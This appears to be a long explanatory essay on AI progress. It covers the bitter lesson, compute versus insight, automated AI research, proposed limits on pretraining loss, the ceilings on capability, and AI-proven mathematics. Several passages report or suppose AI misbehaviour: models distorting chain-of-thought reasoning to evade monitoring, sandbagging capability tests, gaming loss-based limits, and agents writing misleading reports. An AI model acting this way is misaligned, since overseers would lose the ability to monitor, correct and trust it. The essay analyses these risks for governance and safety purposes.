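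- **Speech recognition.** In the 1970s, some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did more computation and used less of this knowledge beat them, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.

Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2008, that growing computing power steadily reduces how well people must understand cognition to build an AI, because it makes brute force and poorly understood techniques more likely to work. Evolution is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding involved. Sutton presents the pattern as advice to researchers, but Yudkowsky saw it as a danger, because more computing power does not make it easier to build an AI whose goals match people's.

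### What people built into the methods that scale

Some of the winning systems Sutton cites contained a lot of human knowledge. Deep Blue evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, many of which its developers worked out with grandmasters' help. The first version of AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, although a later version used no human games and was stronger.

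The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He points out that convolutional networks, then deep learning's main success in image recognition, depend on a human idea. Because an object can appear anywhere in a picture, the network should look for the same patterns everywhere. Suppose a layer takes a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and produces 64 maps of the same size. Learning every connection separately would require about 200 million parameters, while a convolutional layer that looks at 3 by 3 pixels at a time has 1,728.

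Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few things worth building into a system. He objects to hand-coding the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, and wants researchers to build in only the methods that let a system discover such things itself. On this reading, his lesson still requires insight, because someone has to find a general method that scales well, and most don't.

Language models fit the lesson less well than chess programs do, because they use huge amounts of compute but learn from human writing. You On AI's *The Bitter Lesson*, an online guide, mentions historians' argument that the scaled systems absorbed human knowledge more than they beat it. Trillions of words that people had already written replaced the rules they used to write for the machine. The guide adds that present systems still fall short of Sutton's aim of AI that can discover things as people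 do.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are enough like search and learning for the lesson to apply, and what researchers should do about the rest. Chess, Go and speech recognition all have a clear measure of success and plenty of examples or simulated games. More compute helps less with problems that lack both.

### Trading compute for insight

Insight, data and compute can partly replace each other. In the simulation by Thompson and colleagues, knowing in advance which factors mattered reduced the data needed by a factor of 100.

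Google researchers found the same trade-off in image recognition in 2020. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches and has much less built-in knowledge of space than a convolutional network. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when they trained it on 1.3 million pictures, but better when they first trained it on about 300 million, because the extra pictures made up for the missing built-in knowledge.

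How long an insight stays valuable therefore depends on how fast the other inputs grow. If an idea saves a fixed factor G of compute, and the compute available for training grows by a factor g each year, developers without the idea catch up after

years = ln G / ln g

Nesov estimates that compute grows 3.55-fold a year. At that rate, developers without an idea worth a tenfold increase in compute catch up in 1.8 years with those who have it, so waiting for more chips is often easier than having the idea. If budgets stop growing and compute grows only because it gets cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year, catching up takes 6.8 years. Sutton's argument depends on computing getting steadily cheaper, so it is weaker if data and compute stay scarce.

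The formula doesn't apply to an idea like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute, so understanding which methods will scale matters in either case.

The same trade-off applies to choosing experiments. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works and a lab has enough compute for 330 tests. If it picks ideas at random, its chance of finding at least one that works is 28%. If its researchers judge ideas well enough that one in 100 of their picks works, the chance is 96%. With random picks, the lab would need ten times as many tests to reach 96%, so good judgement can make up for a shortage of compute.

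Pachocki thinks insight and compute are more closely tied than this. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, and says that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If so, a shortage of compute would make good ideas both more valuable and harder to find.

### Progress without new theory

Automation might supply the missing insight, or it might only search faster. Patel argues that a faster search would be enough. He starts with mathematics, where an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either.

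He expects this kind of ability to matter more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they often value a new concept more than the answer to a particular question, whereas AI labs mainly want methods that work. Patel adds that the past 15 years of deep learning needed little new theory. Trying huge numbers of well-defined ideas and borrowing from neighbouring fields would therefore bring large gains.

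His claim that the Transformer could have come two years earlier draws on a half-finished essay by his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher. Attention lets a model draw directly on earlier parts of a text. Before the 2017 Transformer paper, many researchers had recognized that it could carry information across long sequences and allow more of the training to run in parallel.

The dates mostly support Douglas. Attention in its modern form appeared in 2014. Residual connections, which help signals pass through many layers, appeared in December 2015, though a related design was a few months older. Layer normalization, a relative of batch normalization, appeared in July 2016. All three parts were therefore available by late 2016, but an inventor in mid-2015 would have had to find substitutes for some of them.

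A search might have found the Transformer's combination of techniques. If a researcher in late 2016 had listed 50 known techniques and the right design used four of them, there would have been 230,300 combinations to test. Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's advantage in training runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a graphics card available in 2016 could finish in under an hour. At an hour per run, testing every combination would have taken one card about 26 years, less than half the GPU time that Google used for its first large architecture search.

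The real problem was harder than this, because the parts fit together in many ways and each design needs its own settings. Someone also had to think of removing the step-by-step memory that every leading language model then used. The insight was in making the list, and language models may now be able to do that too, since they were trained on the literature of many fields.

Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve without gaming them. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* by proposing several measures that do not depend on the training method: loss on unseen text, how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He also argues that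 improvements usually carry over from one measure to another. For example, researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation, but it turned out to work for text and images generally.

Wu's objection is still reasonable. Loss is easy to measure but an incomplete guide to capability, as GPT-4.5 and o3 showed. The relativity test measures discovery better, but while every method fails, it can't show which of two is closer to passing. Successful methods like the Transformer are also a biased sample, because people forget the many methods that improved one benchmark and nothing else.

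Patel's other reply is that the data improvements he and Han measured came mainly from better filtering and better ways to make synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in the subjects the text covers. This describes public pretraining data well but RL less well, since RL still depends on paid experts in many fields.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees with Patel about the engineering but expects a different result. He predicts that models will surpass people at engineering large GPU clusters within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it will make the models very different in nature. On his view, good ideas become more valuable as execution gets easier, so human insight becomes the next bottleneck.

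The evidence fits Lambert's account of the present better than Patel's account of the near future, because agents have so far been good at tuning existing methods and poor at inventing new ones. But mathematics also seemed to need human insight until recently, and a search that improves existing methods could make a lot of progress before it needed a new one. Such a search would work least well if Sutskever is right that AI needs a different way of learning, because pursuing the best score on today's measures might then lead away from the better method.

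### Methods that work and that nobody understands

Researchers already adopt methods they can't explain. In 2020, Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, tested several variants of one of its layers and found that some worked better. In his paper, he offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". One of those variants, SwiGLU, is now common in large language models.

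Automated research could make this normal. Karpathy's agent found about 20 changes to nanochat that worked together. Removing them one at a time to learn what each contributes would take 20 more training runs. Because changes can also depend on each other, a researcher might test removing every pair, which takes another 190 runs, or test every possible combination, which takes over a million. A lab that only wants a better model has little reason to do these runs, and the agent's next round of changes would begin before anyone had studied the first round.

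People could still read the code, which is far shorter and clearer than a trained network. They could learn from it what a method does, but they may still not know why it helps. The agents' explanations are not yet reliable, since the agents produced misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test.

A lab that doesn't know why a method works can't easily tell when the method will stop working or what else it changes. Suppose an automated search finds a form of RL that raises test scores partly by making a model's written reasoning shorter and harder for people to follow. The scores would show only the improvement, but a person who knew why the method worked might notice that the reasoning had become less readable.

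Automation could also produce understanding, if labs used it for that. Pachocki wants automated research to work on new theories and ways to monitor AI, as well as on capabilities. A lab could judge an AI system's explanations by whether they correctly predict the results of experiments nobody has run yet. That would make understanding a measurable target, though a theory can predict well and still be too complicated for a person to follow.

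### Limits on loss until understanding catches up

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he also proposed a way to keep capabilities from advancing faster than understanding. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The proposal concerns knowledge of what trained models do and does not require a theory of intelligence or of training.

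OpenAI's main tool for this is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI tries to reward only the result, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki warns that the tool is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning, which is a good argument for tying the limit to pretraining loss in particular.

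Kaplan also wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research") summarises these drawbacks.

- **Loss misses the gains from RL**, such as those between GPT-4o and o3.
- **Developers can change the number.** The measured loss depends on how a lab sets up its training and on the format of the test.
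- **A limit would push labs toward RL**, which may be more dangerous than pretraining.

The first drawback also affects older rules. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. A loss limit would at least account for better algorithms and data, which a limit on training compute does not.

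Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate the second drawback in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* with a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test contain a Z and the model gives each a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8, and the average loss for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would rise from 0.761 to about 0.89, close to GPT-4o's 0.904. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch obvious tricks by inspecting the training code and data, and by briefly training the model to reveal hidden abilities. They are less sure that auditors could always tell gaming from a legitimate change of method.

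Pachocki's own essay supports Kaplan's third point. It describes how a model that seems to have good values can learn to distort its reasoning to reach very hard goals after enough training on them. More RL on a fixed base model is this kind of training. Larsen and colleagues add that existing base models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to make AI smarter without crossing the loss limit.

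A limit would also leave labs free to keep looking for better methods, a risk Anthropic has warned about, according to Lorica. If those methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a lab could use a ninefold gain as soon as a two-year pause ended, and so could a rival that stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. They support the proposal even without that addition, because the benefit of the extra time can outweigh the downside of faster progress after the pause.

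According to oaoage, Anthropic prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers than loss is, but they are harder to define, and a model that can evade monitoring might do badly on purpose when developers test it for that ability.

Neither company has settled what would count as enough understanding to continue. If the milestone were a theory of generalization, Pachocki's view implies that labs would wait a long time, or until the more powerful AI that the limit is meant to delay could help them. If it were a score on a monitoring test, labs could reach it sooner, but they would be relying on which monitors have worked so far, with no theory to predict whether those monitors would work on a smarter model.

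## How far capabilities could grow

A limit on loss would slow AI progress without changing where it eventually stops. Forecasts of how fast AI will progress are of little use for predicting how far it will go. Suppose one research programme makes its software ten times as efficient every month but runs out of improvements after a millionfold gain, while another makes its software ten times as efficient every year until it has gained a factor of 10¹³. The first finishes in six months and the second takes 13 years, but the second programme's software ends up ten million times as efficient as the first's.

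The returns to research (r) help to estimate how fast AI could progress. Where progress stops depends on how much further software can improve, and on whether better software can provide every ability or only some.

### What the floor in a scaling law means

The Chinchilla scaling law seems to imply a limit on how far capabilities could grow, because its formula for loss includes a floor, E, that no amount of data or compute can get below. Near the floor, further training on the same kind of text would barely lower the loss.

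But the floor limits only how well anything can predict that text, and predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Someone who keeps a weather diary reads the temperature off a thermometer, but a model has to forecast the weather to predict tomorrow's entry. A model at the floor would forecast as well as the earlier entries allow, even if the diarist could not forecast at all.

Loss is also an average, so it can hide large gains in skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a difficult argument. If a model's probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by ln 90 / 10,000, or about 0.0005. That drop is too small to notice on a loss curve, even though the model now usually gets the decisive steps right.

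Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't aim at the floor at all, and the best solution to a task may be one that no text contains.

### How much more efficient software could become

Davidson and Houlden assume in their forecast that software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before it reaches its limits. A year of that progress multiplies effective compute by about ten, so this is roughly a 10⁶-fold to 10¹⁶-fold increase.

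The reasoning starts from the human brain, which proves that at least one very efficient learner is possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, gave an earlier version. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They projected that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train and counted the difference as five orders of magnitude of room for better software. (This works only if the model and the person end up about equally capable.)

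They then argued that software could go well past the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and their learning material could be much better. Brains are also limited by biological constraints, and evolution found their design by blind search. Davidson estimated these factors at another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17 with a midpoint of 13.

The first step looks smaller for the models of 2026, because most of that year's Claude models are at most two orders of magnitude above the brain. With the second step unchanged, the total falls to between 6 and 14 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10.

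The second step is mostly guesswork. In a comment on Davidson and Houlden's forecast, Davidson said the method was to ask various people how software might beat the brain and by how much, then have others review the answers.

Even the bottom of the range would be a very large change. Davidson and Houlden cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that a millionfold gain might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast, with the remaining factor of 250 going to greater ability. A lab that started with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would end with 30 million. Each would outperform the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert outperforms a typical one.

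Better hardware would add to this. Davidson and colleagues estimate these limits:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in effective compute |
| --- | --- |
| Software | 10¹³ |
| Chip technology | 10² with present kinds of chip, 10⁶ near the physical limit |
| Number of chips | 10⁵ with solar power on Earth, another 10⁹ with solar power from space |

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information sets a physical limit on chip efficiency. One joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. At ten erasures per operation, an ideal chip would perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times as many as today's chips. Energy supply limits the number of chips. AI could use 100 times its present share of the world's electricity, and solar power on Earth could raise the total electricity supply about 3,000-fold.

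### The honeybee calculation

On Forethought's podcast, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discussed a more exotic estimate, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

By the Chinchilla standard for balancing model size and training data, the human brain is far too large for the amount of experience it gets. If each of its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, and each second of a 30-year life as one training example, the brain gets about 10⁹ examples. That is one example for every 100,000 parameters, whereas Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every parameter.

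A better-balanced learner with the same total compute would have a smaller brain and a longer life. At one example per second, reaching 20 examples per parameter would require shrinking the brain 1,400-fold and lengthening the life 1,400-fold, to about 42,000 years. At nine minutes per example, both factors rise to about 33,000, which leaves 3 billion synapses and a million years of learning. A honeybee has about a million neurons and something like a billion synapses, so this brain would be roughly the size of the honeybee brain in the claim.

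Tillman doubts the estimate because it rests on Chinchilla scaling, a formula that already fails for the real brain. With a billion examples, the data penalty alone would be about 1.24, five times Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. The formula therefore implies that people understand far less than Chinchilla did. A formula this wrong about the real brain is a poor guide to how much a resized brain would gain.

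The calculation also leaves out the difficulty of getting experience. An animal gets only one lifetime of experience, so a large brain that learns a lot from each example may suit it well. A million copies of an AI system could gather a million years of experience in one year, but they would still need a million years' worth of things to learn from.

### Going beyond human data

Where a program can check the answers, AI systems have already gone beyond what people could teach them. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi. Before each move it searched ahead, using a neural network to guess which moves were promising. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to guess what the search had found and to predict the winner, so the next search started from better guesses. In a 1,000-game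 match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

The rules of a board game determine who has won, and a proof checker can determine whether a mathematical argument is correct. In early 2026, AI systems were proving minor conjectures. In May, one of them disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

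On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly bounds how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

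The next day, Lean's users certified the proof, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the theorem as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

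Because Lean can check a proof, people can rely on the result before anyone understands it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof in ordinary prose, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

Human knowledge contributed much more here than it did to AlphaZero. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. One number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof shows that a model trained on human mathematics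 can help to reach results no person had reached, but not that the model could have done so alone. Better evidence that a model can reach new results alone comes from OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which, Torres reports, came from a single prompt.

### The parts of mathematics beyond proof

In August, Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that automating proof would not end human mathematics. He points out that calculation once took up half of a mathematician's working life. Computers took over calculation and then much of equation solving, and people moved on to other things. If AI takes over proof, he argues, the deeper work of choosing which questions to ask and opening new fields will remain.

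There are more possible mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that proved one every microsecond without knowing which ones mattered would almost never reach an interesting one. Mathematicians find good questions without going through the bad ones, and Ord sees little evidence either way on whether AI can. There is no good test of this skill, so developers lack a good score to train AI on.

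Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. If a theorem takes 300 bits to state, the yes-or-no question contains 299 of them and the answer adds one. This measures length better than difficulty, since finding that one bit for the Riemann hypothesis took 167 years. Ord counts the proof as part of the answer when someone asks for one. The hypothesis fits on one line and its proof takes 17 million lines, so in this case most of the information was in the answer.

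Ord's stronger example is the creation of new fields of mathematics. The basic ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry need so little background that someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took two thousand years to think of them. Mathematicians were not short of data, and proving theorems faster would not have helped because nobody had stated the questions. Ord thinks AI may learn to create new fields too, perhaps very quickly.

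### What cheaper learning cannot replace

Mathematicians can get new results by thinking alone, but most other fields depend on facts about the world. Suppose 1,000 theories fit everything known equally well, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Even a perfect learner would need about ten experiments to find the right theory, because each result can at best rule out half of the remaining theories. Someone who tested the theories one at a time would need about 500 experiments on average, so better learning can eliminate most of them, but about ten would still be necessary.

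Feedback can also be slow. If ten experiments each take a year and the choice of the next one depends on the last result, the work takes ten years, however fast the system thinks. If all ten can run at once, it takes one year. AI systems would have good reason to redesign experiments to run in parallel, but some processes, such as ageing or the wear on a bridge, are hard to speed up.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues more broadly that the data needed for most tasks do not exist yet. Models learned to program from huge numbers of actual programs. For most other work, people left descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Reed compares training on such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. If there are no relevant data, even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency would not help.

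On this view, simulation can fill only some of the gap. An AI company has to offer a new product to customers to find out what they will pay for it, because that depends on millions of people who have not yet seen it.

Relevant data exist for many jobs. People learn a good deal from books before they start work, and an AI system that learned as well as they do could too. But some skills are specific to one role in one organisation. Davidson accepts in his Forethought essay that AI would have to learn these slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job.

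Tasks without a reliable check create a different problem, described by Goodhart's law. A measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed notes that even in programming, where checks are unusually good, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. An AI system that improved itself in isolation might therefore look far more capable than it would be in use.

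### Deriving general relativity from what was known in 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of general intelligence: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have no results from later experiments, so it would have to find the theory by thinking about what was already known.

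Tom Zahavy, a researcher at the same company, had argued a month earlier in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models would fail. The paper distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have derived general relativity's consequences from Einstein's premises, but could not have formed those premises, because there were too few observations for induction to work on. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a model that can simulate the physical world.

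Early attempts have gone badly. The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* summarised them in *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (2026) ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), drawing on a report in *Nature*. One independent researcher trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the right idea, but it mostly imitated the style of old physics books. A team tried to exclude everything after 1930 from its model's training data, but some later text slipped in, so the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s.

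In a third experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems instead of old books. The systems all obeyed Newton's laws, but the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one.

These failures are weaker evidence of AI's limits than they seem. Text from before 1911 is a tiny fraction of a leading model's training data, so the test measures sample efficiency as well as originality. The test would be much fairer for a learner that needed as little text as a person does.

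Success would also be open to interpretation. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need. Ord could say that a model starting from what was known then had been given the best question and did not have to find it. Reasoning alone also did not settle which theory of gravity was right in Einstein's time. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory in which the sun does not bend starlight, and in 1919 astronomers photographed an eclipse to find out whether it does.
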